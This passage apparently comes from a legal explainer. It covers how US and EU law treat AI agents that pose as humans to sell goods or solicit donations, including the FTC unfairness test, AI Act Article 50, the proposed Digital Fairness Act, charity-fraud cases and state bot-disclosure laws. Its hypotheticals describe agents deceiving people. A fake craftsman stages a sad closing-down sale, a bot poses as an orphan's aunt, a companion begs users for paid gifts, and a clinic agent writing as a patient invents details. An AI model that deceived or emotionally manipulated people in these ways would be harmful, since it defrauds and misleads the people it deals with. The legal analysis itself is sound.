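The American unfairness test doesn't require a falsehood, so the contrast is only partial. The FTC's 1980 statement cites undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as selling sham cures to people with cancer, as an example of an unfair practice. But it also says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. To challenge a sales pitch that makes customers feel guilty, a regulator would therefore have to base its case on the money lost and explain why a customer who knew the price couldn't simply decline.

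The American caution has some merit. Real craftsmen do go out of business, customers may want to know in time to help, and a rule against lying doesn't stop the craftsmen from telling them. But such a rule gives the regulator little to work with once the seller has disclosed everything. If Henrik's company admitted that he was an AI character and kept the sad letter, the deception case would largely disappear, although the letter might still sell bags.

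### When the AI Act applies

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's separate duties to reveal that a person is dealing with AI, in Article 50, have no such threshold of harm.

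The authority doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to cause harm, because a distorting effect is enough. Financial harm counts, and so does harm that builds up over time. Romance-baiting that empties a person's savings would clearly qualify. Henrik's agent also deceives people, but $64 is hard to call significant harm to one buyer. An authority could add up the losses of thousands of buyers, since the Act also mentions harm to groups, but it is unsettled how far that reasoning can go. Consumer law doesn't require significant harm, so it is the better tool against small overcharges.

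For the ban on exploiting vulnerability, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines count poverty and debt as specific social or economic situations, but not loneliness, because anyone can feel it. They add that exploiting loneliness might still fall under the ban on manipulative techniques. For Leo's 34-year-old user, a regulator would therefore have to show manipulation and then argue that $140 a month, together with any psychological harm, is significant. If the user is 15, her age counts as a vulnerability, so the regulator would not need to show manipulation but would still have to argue that the harm is significant.

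### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in all 27 member states without needing national laws. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the directive's general tests and list of banned practices, so Henrik's false closing-down sale would remain illegal for the same reason as now. The bigger change for his company would be in enforcement, because the Commission could itself investigate widespread breaches across the EU and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

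The new rules on design matter more for Leo. Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that a new part of the blacklist would ban ten specific practices, from false low-stock claims to nagging pop-ups. None of the practices she names is a plea from a character. It is also debatable whether a chatbot's sentence counts as part of an interface, though a company that tunes its software to sell gifts surely operates the interface through which it sells them.

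The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so consumer law could cover a character's plea not to log off even if the user buys nothing. Article 17 recognises that some AI interactions encourage compulsive use, but mainly requires companies to let people switch such features off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this puts the work on users. She notes that the Commission considered turning these features off by default and rejected the idea partly to avoid disrupting business models. Her objection is especially strong for AI companions, because the person most attached to Leo is the least likely to look for a switch that makes him less affectionate.

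Experts disagree about how much the proposal would help vulnerable people. It would extend the special protection for vulnerable groups to people in a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome this in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026) as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that loneliness or distress can change how people respond to commercial pressure, and complains that being vulnerable would no longer be enough. Both readings are fair, because a lonely user could qualify for the first time, but only by showing that her loneliness was grave. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog adds that the Commission's preferred option had included a general ban on personalised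 advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on such advertising leaves it out.

Under the proposal, the Commission could add new practices to the digital part of the blacklist without going back to the legislature. It could probably use this power to ban paid gifts that a character begs for. Sibony and colleagues point out that the power doesn't extend to the rest of the list, so the Commission could not use it to reword the old entry on the trader's livelihood. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions on the proposal. It would apply only 12 months after entering into force, and until then the 2005 Directive remains the law.

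## Are appeals for donations covered by the same rules?

Lying to collect donations is illegal, just as lying to sell a product is, but different laws usually apply. Most consumer statutes protect buyers, and donors aren't buying anything, so American donors rely more on fraud law and charity law. These can be harder to use because fraud requires proof of intent. The Supreme Court has also given charitable appeals stronger constitutional protection than advertisements, which limits what states can make fundraisers disclose.

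### Why a gift is not a purchase

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers the promotion, sale and supply of goods and services. The man behind Mira, the invented orphan, supplies neither, so European prosecutors would have to charge him under national fraud laws. Some American statutes have the same limit. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act applies to transactions that result in, or are meant to result in, the sale or lease of goods or services.

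Section 5 of the FTC Act applies even without a sale, but the only corporations it covers are those that operate for their own profit or that of their members. The FTC therefore can't normally sue a genuine charity, though it can sue a sham one. In 2015, the FTC, all 50 states and the District of Columbia sued four supposed cancer charities that had allegedly taken more than $187 million from donors. The FTC could also sue Mira's creator, an individual who keeps the money, but it probably couldn't sue the children's clinic whose AI agent writes to donors as Grace.

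### Fraud law, registers and phone calls

Federal prosecutors use the mail and wire fraud statutes against dishonest charity appeals, as the United States and the Federal Trade Commission explained in a brief to the Supreme Court. Wire fraud means using interstate or international electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money by deception, which describes Mira's appeal. States can also prosecute such an appeal as theft.

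Charitable-solicitation acts add duties that apply even when no one has lied. Many states adopted these acts in the 1970s and 1980s, after press reports that well-known charities were spending most of their money on administration, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Charitable solicitation*. Almost all states now require charities and professional fundraisers to register and report their fundraising costs, and donors can generally read the reports. State attorneys general usually enforce these laws. Registration helps donors who look up a charity before giving, but it won't deter an anonymous swindler.

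Paid fundraisers who telephone people must also follow the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, which Congress extended to charitable appeals in 2001. The caller must promptly name the charity and say that the call is to ask for a donation, and must not misrepresent the charity's purpose, how it will use the gift or what share it will receive. The rule doesn't require a caller to say whether it is human. It also doesn't cover charities that make their own calls, or appeals in an online chat.

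A separate federal law restricts calls that use an artificial voice. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that the law covers AI-generated voices. A charity would generally need a donor's consent before calling her mobile phone with an AI voice, but the clinic's agent could still type to her as Grace.

### How the Supreme Court limited fundraising laws

In 1974 Schaumburg, a suburb of Chicago, barred charities from collecting in the street or door to door unless they spent at least 75% of their receipts directly on charitable purposes. Salaries and overheads did not count as charitable purposes. Citizens for a Better Environment, which sent out canvassers to discuss pollution and ask for money, couldn't meet the requirement, so the village refused it a permit.

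In *Village of Schaumburg v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a village rule barring charities with high costs from soliciting door to door violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that people who ask for donations usually also inform and persuade, and that much of this speech would stop if they couldn't ask for money. The Court also found high costs a poor sign of fraud, because a group that does research or campaigning may properly spend most of its money on staff.

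North Carolina tried a more flexible law after a study found that its largest professional fundraisers had kept well over half of what they collected. The law presumed that a fee above 35% was unreasonable, but let the fundraiser argue otherwise. It also required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what share of their collections over the past year had reached charities. The Court struck down both provisions, along with a licensing rule, in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988).

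The state argued that the disclosure concerned only the fundraiser's profit and was therefore commercial speech, which governments can regulate more freely. The Court replied that the commercial part of an appeal can't be separated from the rest, so the disclosure rule had to meet the strict test for fully protected speech. The rule failed partly because small and unpopular charities often have high costs and would have to begin every appeal with an unflattering figure. The Court predicted that on the telephone "the disclosure will be the last words spoken" before the donor hangs up. The state could instead publish fundraisers' accounts and prosecute those who lied.

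The third case, *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), concerned fundraisers who collected about $7.1 million for a Vietnam veterans' charity and kept slightly more than $6 million. Callers told one donor who asked about expenses that at least 90% went to the veterans, and told another that everyone involved was a volunteer. The Illinois courts dismissed the state's fraud claims because they believed the earlier decisions required it.

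The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and let the claims proceed. It held that the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud, so a state may sue over false statements about how donations will be used. Charging a high fee is not fraud in itself, nor is failing to volunteer the fee. The Court was reassured that Illinois had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the fundraisers knew a material statement was false, meant to mislead donors and succeeded.

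### Must an AI fundraiser introduce itself?

California's bot law doesn't cover donations. If a state required every AI agent to identify itself before asking for one, the best support for the rule would be a footnote in *Riley*. The footnote says that a state may require a fundraiser "to disclose unambiguously his or her professional status", because that requirement is narrow enough to satisfy the First Amendment. "I am an AI" is just as short and factual, and it tells the donor about the speaker without saying anything unflattering about the charity's finances. In an online chat, a label can also stay on the screen without interrupting the appeal.

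Justice Scalia joined the rest of the opinion but rejected the footnote. He thought a state may punish particular deceptions but may not force fundraisers to disclose facts when they have misled nobody. The footnote also wasn't needed to decide the case, so it doesn't bind later courts. A state could protect donors with less interference by forbidding an agent to claim to be human and requiring it to answer truthfully when a donor asks.

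Later decisions have strengthened that side. Volokh (2019) writes that the Court "powerfully reaffirmed" the right not to speak in two 2018 cases. One of them, *NIFLA v. Becerra*, concerned notices that California required in pregnancy centres, including one stating that a centre had no medical licence. The Court found the state's justification for that notice purely hypothetical. A state that wanted AI fundraisers to identify themselves would therefore need evidence that donors are being misled and that this matters to them.

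In his dissent in *Riley*, Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that the Court was only guessing how donors would react to a disclosure. Researchers have since tested this for AI, but their results conflict. *AI helps until you say it does* (Niu, Wang and colleagues) gave people fundraising letters written by humans or AI. Both increased donations by similar amounts, but the increase disappeared when the letter disclosed that AI had written or edited it. A charity could cite this result to show that the label would end the conversation, as the Court feared in 1988, while a state could cite it to show that donors care about AI and that hiding it affects their choice.

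Other experiments suggest that a label needn't be so costly. Chicago Booth's *Who’s asking?* describes one in which 345 people read an appeal for a fictional girl with a serious illness, and could give her any part of 100 tokens that the researchers later converted into money. Participants knew whether the fundraiser was human or AI. A human did best when telling the story in the third person, and an AI did best in the first:

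| Fundraiser | First person ("I") | Third person ("she") |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 69.8 tokens | 44.8 tokens |
| Human | 50.2 tokens | 74.7 tokens |

The best AI appeal raised nearly as much as the best human one, and AI messages that tried to pass as human did worse. If this is right, Grace's charity could label its agent and lose little or nothing. But changing a pronoun altered gifts by about 25 tokens, roughly one standard deviation. That effect is suspiciously large, since many findings about giving have shrunk when other researchers tried to replicate them.

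A charity may also be able to reduce the label's effect on donations. MarketSmart's *1 Fundraising finding* summarises experiments in which disclosing AI use reduced donations, unless the charity explained that it used AI "to reduce costs and provide more help for children." A law that requires only the label would let a charity add this explanation. In another of the experiments, people could pay any amount for a canvas bag, with the proceeds going to a children's charity. Disclosing AI use reduced donations when the charity itself offered the bag but not when a company did, apparently because donors expect something from a charity that they don't expect from a company.

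A court would probably uphold a rule limited to live conversations in which donors are likely to mistake the agent for a person. A rule covering every letter that AI helped to write would be harder to defend. In two experiments with about 650 people each, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, found that short posts by GPT-4.5 raised slightly more for real charities than posts by human writers did. The researchers didn't reveal who wrote the posts, but they had told the model to avoid false claims. The model was doing the work of a copywriter, and charities don't normally name their copywriters.

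### The orphan and the clinic

Mira's creator has no serious defence. It doesn't matter that he never read his agent's individual messages, because he set up the scheme and knew its central claim was false. *Madigan* also rules out a free-speech defence.

He has probably broken charity-registration laws too, although Mira isn't a charity. Some states exempt an appeal for a named person from registration if she receives all the money, but Mira receives none of it. This violation adds little to the case. The main practical difficulty is finding him, because he is anonymous and took the later donations in cryptocurrency. The donors gave $50 each on average, so few of them would pay a lawyer to look for him. An attorney general can treat their losses as a single $40,000 fraud and demand the crowdfunding site's records, which should show where it sent the early donations.

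The clinic is easy to find, but it may not have done anything illegal. Donors' money goes where the agent promised, and Grace agreed to the use of her story. The clinic can also point out that fundraising letters are often signed by someone who didn't write them. But donors don't expect the person who signed a letter to be waiting for their reply. In the chat, a donor who asks about Grace's daughter gets an immediate answer in Grace's name, which strongly implies that Grace is there. A state could argue that this is a false statement and not just a failure to disclose a fact, but it would still have to show that the statement mattered to donors.

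If the agent's claim that the daughter had started school is false, it may have misled donors without anyone committing fraud. Consumer law covers innocent false statements, but the fraud claim in *Madigan* required the speaker to know the statement was false, and nobody at the clinic knew what the agent would write. A prosecutor might argue that using software known to invent details is reckless, which some fraud laws treat as equivalent to knowledge. A state could also try to make charities strictly liable for false statements, but charities would object that the Court allowed the suit in *Madigan* partly because fraud was so hard to prove. The clinic could avoid such false claims by making the agent say it doesn't know when Grace's account doesn't answer a question.

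If the clinic hired a commercial fundraiser whose software wrote as Grace, stricter rules could apply. The Illinois law quoted in *Madigan* requires paid fundraisers to reveal promptly that they are professionals and, when speaking aloud, to give the solicitor's true name. A voice agent has no true name, and giving the name "Grace" would plainly not meet this requirement. It is unsettled whether a company that only supplies the software counts as a paid fundraiser. The case for treating it as one would be stronger if the company took a share of each donation.

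### Composite patients and generated faces

Charities sometimes combine several patients' experiences into one character to protect their privacy. The resulting story is false as a biography, although each part happened to someone. Whether the appeal is fraudulent probably depends on what it promises. "Your gift will help children like Amina" can be true even if Amina is a composite, but "your gift will pay for Amina's operation" can't be true, because no such patient exists. Grace's agent creates a composite by accident whenever it fills a gap in her story with a detail that sounds typical of a young patient.

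The British Fundraising Regulator's *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising*, published in December 2025, deals with these cases more directly than American law does. It makes a charity responsible for everything its own and its contractors' AI tools produce, and calls for more openness where the risk of misleading donors is greater. It singles out chatbots and realistic pictures that donors could mistake for real people or situations. A published policy on AI is sometimes enough, but a charity may also have to tell donors about a particular use. Charities should have people check AI content before using it, and should monitor chatbots that answer donors without immediate supervision. By these standards, the notice on the clinic's privacy page is too obscure, and the clinic should have been reviewing its agent's answers.

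The guidance explains how to follow an existing fundraising code and has less force than a statute. But it applies even when a falsehood was unintentional, and it covers many charities that need the advice. James's *New guidance to support charities using AI in fundraising* cites a survey in which 76% of charities were using AI in 2025, up from 61% the year before. SOFII's *New research and free guidelines for fundraisers using AI-generated imagery* describes research in which 94% of the charity staff questioned were unaware of or unclear about their legal duties on AI images. Eighteen organisations in that research had tried such images and then stopped using them.

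The best argument for AI-generated images is that they spare real people. A photograph of a starving or abused child can affect her for the rest of her life, and she is usually too young to give meaningful consent. An AI-generated face avoids this harm and, if clearly labeled, need not deceive anyone. However, in earlier experiments by Arango, people were less willing to donate when they knew that a child's face was AI-generated, partly because they felt less empathy and expected to feel less guilt if they refused. Charities could reduce this effect by giving an ethical reason for using such images.

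*Artificial Authenticity* (2026), a University of East Anglia study, examined 171 AI-generated images from 17 organisations, including Amnesty International and the World Health Organization. Nearly 70% looked like photographs, and poverty was the most common subject. The organisations had labelled 85% of the images as AI-generated, but this didn't prevent a backlash. Of more than 400 public comments, 141 were about ethics and authenticity, 122 were about the quality of the images, and only 80 were about the cause.

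People who comment on a campaign aren't necessarily its donors, and the study didn't measure donations. Ethical Marketing News' *Charities risk losing public trust if AI helps decide who gets support* reports a broader survey that found more tolerance: 40% of people thought it acceptable for charities to use AI-generated images or videos, and 31% did not. Because opinion is divided, a charity should test its own supporters' reactions before replacing its photographs.

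A label also can't correct a misleading picture of poverty. *Rise in AI 'poverty porn' hurting charity sector, research warns* (Civil Society, 2026) reports that the East Anglia researchers found that AI images repeated harmful stereotypes about poverty and race. A charity can be honest that a child is invented and still give donors a false idea of the community she supposedly comes from. The researchers recommend that local people help write the prompts and approve the results.

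### When no charity is involved

Someone who raises money online for a sick neighbour is usually not running a charity, so much of charity law doesn't apply. The EU's crowdfunding regulation doesn't cover these appeals either, because it applies only to loans and investments. California has regulated charitable fundraising platforms since 2023, but mainly to protect gifts to charities. Fraud law still applies to personal appeals, but donors often get more practical help from the fundraising site's own terms. GoFundMe, the best-known site, requires organisers to describe their appeals truthfully and promises to refund donors if there is fraud.

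A case from 2017 shows how the two work together. A couple in New Jersey said that a homeless veteran had spent his last $20 on petrol for the woman when her car ran out. More than 14,000 people gave over $400,000 to help him. The man really was homeless, but the three of them had made up the story, and the couple spent much of the money on themselves. All three pleaded guilty to criminal charges. GoFundMe refunded the donors before the prosecutions ended.

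That fraud came to light because the man complained that the couple were withholding his money. Mira doesn't exist and so can't complain, and a refund promise may do little for donors who never find that out. Identity checks can confirm who the organiser is without confirming that the child exists. A site that paid the hospital directly would make an invented patient much less profitable. But its terms cover only payments made through the site, so the donors whom Mira's aunt persuaded to send cryptocurrency could not claim refunds from it.

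## What do bot-disclosure laws require, and whom do they miss?

Fraud law and refund promises help a donor only after someone has discovered the lie. Bot-disclosure laws apply earlier, during the conversation. California's law, the oldest in the United States, is so narrow that it appears not to cover pleas for donations. The EU's newer rule covers almost any conversation between a person and an AI system, but the duty falls on whoever builds the system, and a swindler who builds his own has little reason to comply.

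### California's test of intent

Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) after the 2016 elections, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. The law prohibits using a bot online to trick a person in California into a purchase, a sale or a vote, and each of these conditions limits what it covers.

A "bot" is an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. The account of Mira's aunt qualifies because the operator checks on his agent only once a week. OpenAI caught scam workers pasting their targets' messages into ChatGPT, but their accounts don't qualify because a person sent every reply. Most of the romance-baiting workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT mainly to translate and draft, so their accounts don't qualify either. The definition therefore leaves out the mixture of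 human and machine labour that researchers have found in large frauds.

The statute also applies only to communication on a public-facing website, app or social network, so it doesn't cover an AI voice on an ordinary telephone call. It is unclear whether it covers Henrik's emails to customers, because an inbox is hardly public-facing, but the shop that invites people to write to him is.

Intent is the hardest element to prove. The person using the bot must intend to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. Suppose a real leatherworker lets an agent answer customers in his name, and everything it tells them about his bags is true. He probably hasn't broken this law, because he has hidden the software but hasn't deceived anyone about the bags. A prosecutor could argue that the speaker's identity is part of the content,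 but that reading would make the second intent requirement redundant. Henrik's company can't use the leatherworker's defence, because it knows that no craftsman sewed the bags.

Intent is even harder to prove when an agent lies on its own initiative. If a company gave its agent a woman's name and a sales target, and the agent told a customer it was human, the company could say that nobody there meant to mislead anyone. The man behind Mira could not say this, because he invented the aunt so that people would believe she was real.

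Finally, the statute covers only deception aimed at a commercial sale or purchase, or at a vote, and a gift to a sick child is neither. Mira's operator therefore appears not to violate it, even though he passes his bot off as a person and invents everything it tells donors. A prosecutor could argue that the donors are buying an operation for Mira, but they receive nothing in exchange, and the legislature could easily have included donations if it had meant to.

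A person who discloses the bot is not liable under the statute if the disclosure is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. Disclosure does not protect the seller from other laws. If Henrik's company labelled its agent but kept claiming that the bags were hand-sewn, it would still break the law on deceptive advertising.

The statute's ban covers any public-facing website, though guides to the law disagree about whether it applies only to large ones. An anonymous compliance site, *California Bot Disclosure Law (SB 1001)*, tells readers that they must disclose a bot if they are on a platform with at least ten million monthly American users. But that figure appears only in the definition of "online platform", a term the statute uses only to exempt the service providers of such platforms, as the law firm Perkins Coie also explains. The ban would therefore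 cover a bot in a chat window on Henrik's shop, however few visitors the shop had. Because of the exemption, the social network that hosts Mira's account has no duty to donors under this law.

The statute sets no penalty of its own. Mondaq's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* explains that the statute gives individuals no right to sue, but that regulators and plaintiffs may try to enforce it through the state's unfair competition law. Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation under that law. They may gain little by doing so, because anyone who can prove that a seller knowingly deceived customers about what he was selling can usually win an ordinary false-advertising case without also proving that an account was automated. A bill to amend the statute passed the state Assembly in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it back that August, according to LegiScan's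 *CA AB410* (2025).

### Utah, Maine, New Jersey and Colorado

New Jersey followed California in 2020 with a law that also depends on an intent to deceive. Utah and Maine have replaced that requirement in different ways.

The Utah Code requires a supplier that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to say so only if the customer makes "a clear and unambiguous request" to know whether she is dealing with a human or an AI. This rule is easy to follow and enforce, because the chat log contains both the question and the answer. But it protects people who are already suspicious. A customer moved by Henrik's farewell letter is more likely to ask about his hands than whether he is an AI. Even if she writes "Are you real?", the company could argue that she was asking whether the shop was genuine.

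Utah requires some licensed professionals to disclose their use of AI without being asked, in interactions the statute treats as high-risk. The National Law Review lists examples such as those involving health or financial data, or personalised medical, legal or financial advice. An agent's sad story about a workshop is not among them. According to Orrick's *Utah enacts AI disclosure law for consumer transactions* (2025), companies that label their AI at the start of an interaction and throughout it get a safe harbour. The code also bars a company from defending itself against a consumer-protection claim by arguing that the AI made the unlawful statement. That provision may matter more than the disclosure rule because it removes an excuse that sellers with AI agents will want to use.

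Maine's law fits invented craftsmen better. Since September 2025 it has prohibited using an AI chatbot in trade or commerce in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking she is dealing with a human, unless she gets a clear and conspicuous notice. The notice is required even if she never asks whether she is talking to a bot, and the state doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. Henrik's name, face and arthritis would be enough to mislead a reasonable consumer. CompliancePoint's *Maine's New AI Transparency Law* adds that the definition of a chatbot covers speech as well as text. A court would still have to decide whether asking for a gift counts as trade or commerce.

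Colorado's 2024 AI Act had the broadest duty of the five. It would have required disclosure to every consumer who dealt with an AI system, unless it would be obvious to a reasonable person that they were dealing with one. The legislature postponed the act, then repealed it in May 2026, before the duty took effect.

| State | What triggers the duty | When the notice is due | Main enforcer | Penalty |
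|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Using a bot with intent to deceive, for a sale or vote | No fixed moment | Attorney general and local prosecutors | Up to $2,500 per violation, under the unfair competition law |
| New Jersey | Much the same | No fixed moment | Attorney general | Civil penalties |
| Utah | A clear question from the customer | When she asks; unprompted in some professional services | Division of Consumer Protection | Up to $2,500 per violation; up to $5,000 for breaching an order |
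| Maine | A chatbot that may pass for human | No fixed moment | Attorney general | Up to $1,000 |
| Colorado | The 2024 duty never took effect | – | – | – |

Utah's law is set to expire automatically in July 2027. The legislature voted in 2025 to postpone the expiration from May of that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025).

### Europe puts the duty on the builder

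Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets different duties for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. Providers must design conversational systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, and must mark generated content in a machine-readable form that people can't see without a tool. A deployer uses an AI system professionally, and must label deepfakes and some published text on matters of public interest.

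Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), people must get the disclosure by the start of their first interaction, in a form they are likely to notice. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant" or stating that "Services on this website use AI". The system must identify itself as an AI whenever someone asks about its nature or seems confused about it. An AI agent must also reveal whom it is acting for. This may be the more useful fact for a victim of a sympathy scam, because learning that Henrik is an AI working for a trading company contradicts his whole story, while learning only that he is an AI contradicts part of it.

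One prominent notice is usually enough. But the Commission thinks reminders will probably be needed where people may become emotionally attached, as with AI companions, or where children, elderly people or people in distress use the system.

Providers need not give notice when it is obvious that the person is dealing with an AI. The test is whether an average consumer, as consumer law understands the term, would realise this, taking into account who is likely to use the system. The Commission wants to limit the exception to cases where "almost no doubt" remains. It reasons that people may know chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one, and that a human profile picture or a natural voice makes that harder. A coding tool sold only to programmers can rely on the exception, but an agent that answers the public under a person's name almost certainly can't.

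The guidelines cover an AI system that writes to people directly, but not a worker who uses AI to help him write, provided that he properly reviews the messages and sends them himself. They don't exempt a company merely because an employee has the power to step in, a loophole that California's "substantially all" wording leaves open. But a scam worker who reads each draft before sending it is outside both laws.

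### Is an invented person a deepfake?

The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Read literally, the definition might exclude Mira and Henrik, because neither has ever existed.

The Commission reads it more broadly. Its guidelines count content that resembles someone who "can plausibly exist", and they mention realistic AI-generated personas. This suits the purpose of the rule, since an invented face deceives donors as well as a real stranger's does. But this reading strains the word "existing", and the guidelines aren't binding. A defendant with a good lawyer would probably raise the question, which only the EU's Court of Justice can settle.

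If the Commission is right, deployers must label such pictures visibly or audibly, even if they didn't intend to deceive anyone. Openly artistic or fictional works can use a more discreet label. Advertisers can seldom rely on this exception, because the Commission excludes purely commercial material, such as a synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product. A picture that makes goods look better than they are can also be a deepfake, so a picture of a knitted cardigan might need a label if the real cardigan is printed polyester.

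The duty to label text applies only to published text that informs the public about matters of public interest, and the Commission gives ordinary advertisements and product descriptions as examples of text outside it. Henrik's company would have to label his portrait and his voice but not his farewell letter, which probably does more to sell the bags than either. If the company had generated the portrait before 2 August 2026, it wouldn't have to label that either, because the labelling duty isn't retroactive.

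The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) settled the wording of the guidelines on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until they had been translated. The Commission's website now describes them as adopted.

National market-surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50, and anyone can complain to them. The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A ghost store with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €60,000.

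### The four examples under both laws

| Example | California's SB 1001 | Article 50 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The orphan | Appears not to apply: a donation is not a purchase | No notice in the chat and no label on the photographs |
| (b) The workshop | Probably broken, if the emails count as online | No notice in the emails and no label on the portrait |
| (c) The companion | Disclosure protects the company | Notice given |
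| (d) The charity | Appears not to apply: a donation is not a purchase | Notice comes too late, because the donor has to ask |

The EU column shows whether the required information is missing, but not who is responsible. Suppose Henrik's company bought its agent from a software firm. The firm, as provider, had to build in the notice. If the company then deleted the greeting and told the agent to sign as Henrik, Article 50 doesn't expressly require a deployer to put the notice back. The authority would have to argue that the company had become a provider. The Commission accepts this when a company modifies a system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. It is unclear whether rewriting a few lines of instructions is enough. Either way, the company remains responsible for labelling the portrait.

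The clinic's agent writes to donors as Grace. If the clinic developed the agent in-house, it is the provider and must tell donors at the start of the chat that they are talking to an AI. A notice on its privacy page isn't enough, and neither is a truthful answer when a donor asks, although Utah requires only that answer of a seller. Grace's consent doesn't change the duty, because the notice is for the donor's benefit.

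Leo's company complies with both laws, since the sign-up page and a line above every chat identify him as an AI. Under EU consumer law, the company probably also had to tell users this before they subscribed, even if it was obvious. None of these rules affects his request for a $10 bouquet. A state that wants to restrict such requests needs a different kind of law, such as the newer statutes on companion chatbots.

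Article 50 covers Mira's operator, who has the most to hide. Its exemption for personal use doesn't apply to him because he collects money from strangers for six weeks, and the Commission treats regular economic gain as professional activity. The article applies wherever he lives if he can foresee that people in the EU will see the photographs. If he assembled the agent himself, he arguably has to give donors the notice as its provider.

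### Why would a swindler comply?

A scammer whose bot poses as an orphan's aunt wouldn't disclose that she is a bot, because the appeal depends on donors believing in her. He already risks prison for fraud, so a possible fine changes little, especially when the platform doesn't know his name. Disclosure laws therefore work best on companies that can be located and have a reputation to protect, which are the least likely to run this kind of scam.

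The EU's approach has some advantage here because it puts the duty on providers. If every commercial agent identifies itself by default, a swindler has to find one that doesn't or disable the notice, and either step takes some effort and may leave evidence. Article 50 of the AI Act applies to open-source systems but not to a bare model, so someone who downloads a model and builds his own agent is his own provider. Capable models are available to download, so the obstacle is low.

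Disclosure laws may also help investigators. Proving that no seven-year-old named Mira lost her parents in a particular earthquake could take months, but an investigator can establish within minutes, through a test conversation, that an agent denies being an AI. A platform could close the account on that ground alone. In a later fraud trial, evidence that the operator had disabled the notice would help prove his intent. This benefit depends on the law covering donations, which California's doesn't appear to do.

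### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a law that forces people to identify their bots has to satisfy the First Amendment. The person who speaks through a bot has free-speech rights, even though the software does not, and a label makes them begin with a statement they would rather leave out. The label may also change how people receive the rest of the message. A political satirist who runs an automated character could reasonably complain that a notice above every post spoils the joke.

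Bot-disclosure laws could also weaken anonymity in practice. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A bot label needn't name anyone, so requiring one doesn't directly violate the right to anonymous speech. But if someone accuses an anonymous writer of being an unlabelled bot, her easiest way to clear herself is to reveal who she is. People who want to silence her could make the accusation to pressure her into identifying herself.

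Both objections are much weaker when the bot is selling something. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to mention that losing clients might owe court costs. A state may generally make advertisers add factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. "This is an AI" is short, factual, and hard to call controversial, except perhaps in companion apps whose users would rather not be told.

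California's statute is even safer constitutionally, because it punishes only people who intend to deceive, and the First Amendment doesn't protect commercial deception. Its rule on votes is the most vulnerable part, since political speech has the strongest protection. But having to prove intent also makes the statute hard to use. Maine probably has the better compromise for sales. Its rule covers only trade and commerce, and only chatbots that a reasonable consumer might mistake for a person, so it stays close to the advertising cases without requiring the state to prove intent. Extending that rule to fundraisers would be harder, because *Riley* protects charitable appeals.

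### Could Washington override the state laws?

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace the states' differing AI rules with a national policy. It set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also requires the Commerce Department to identify state laws that make models alter truthful outputs, or that might compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The department could include bot-disclosure laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

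The order also directed the FTC to explain how its ban on deceptive practices applies to these laws. In July 2026, after a 2–0 vote, the FTC (2026) published a proposed policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. As Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains, the FTC argues that consumers expect AI systems to aim at accurate and useful answers, so a company may deceive them if it secretly steers its system towards some other objective, ideological or not. If a state law pushes companies into doing this, the FTC argues, federal law overrides it to the extent of the conflict. Its example was Colorado's AI Act, although Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, points out that Colorado had already repealed the rules in question.

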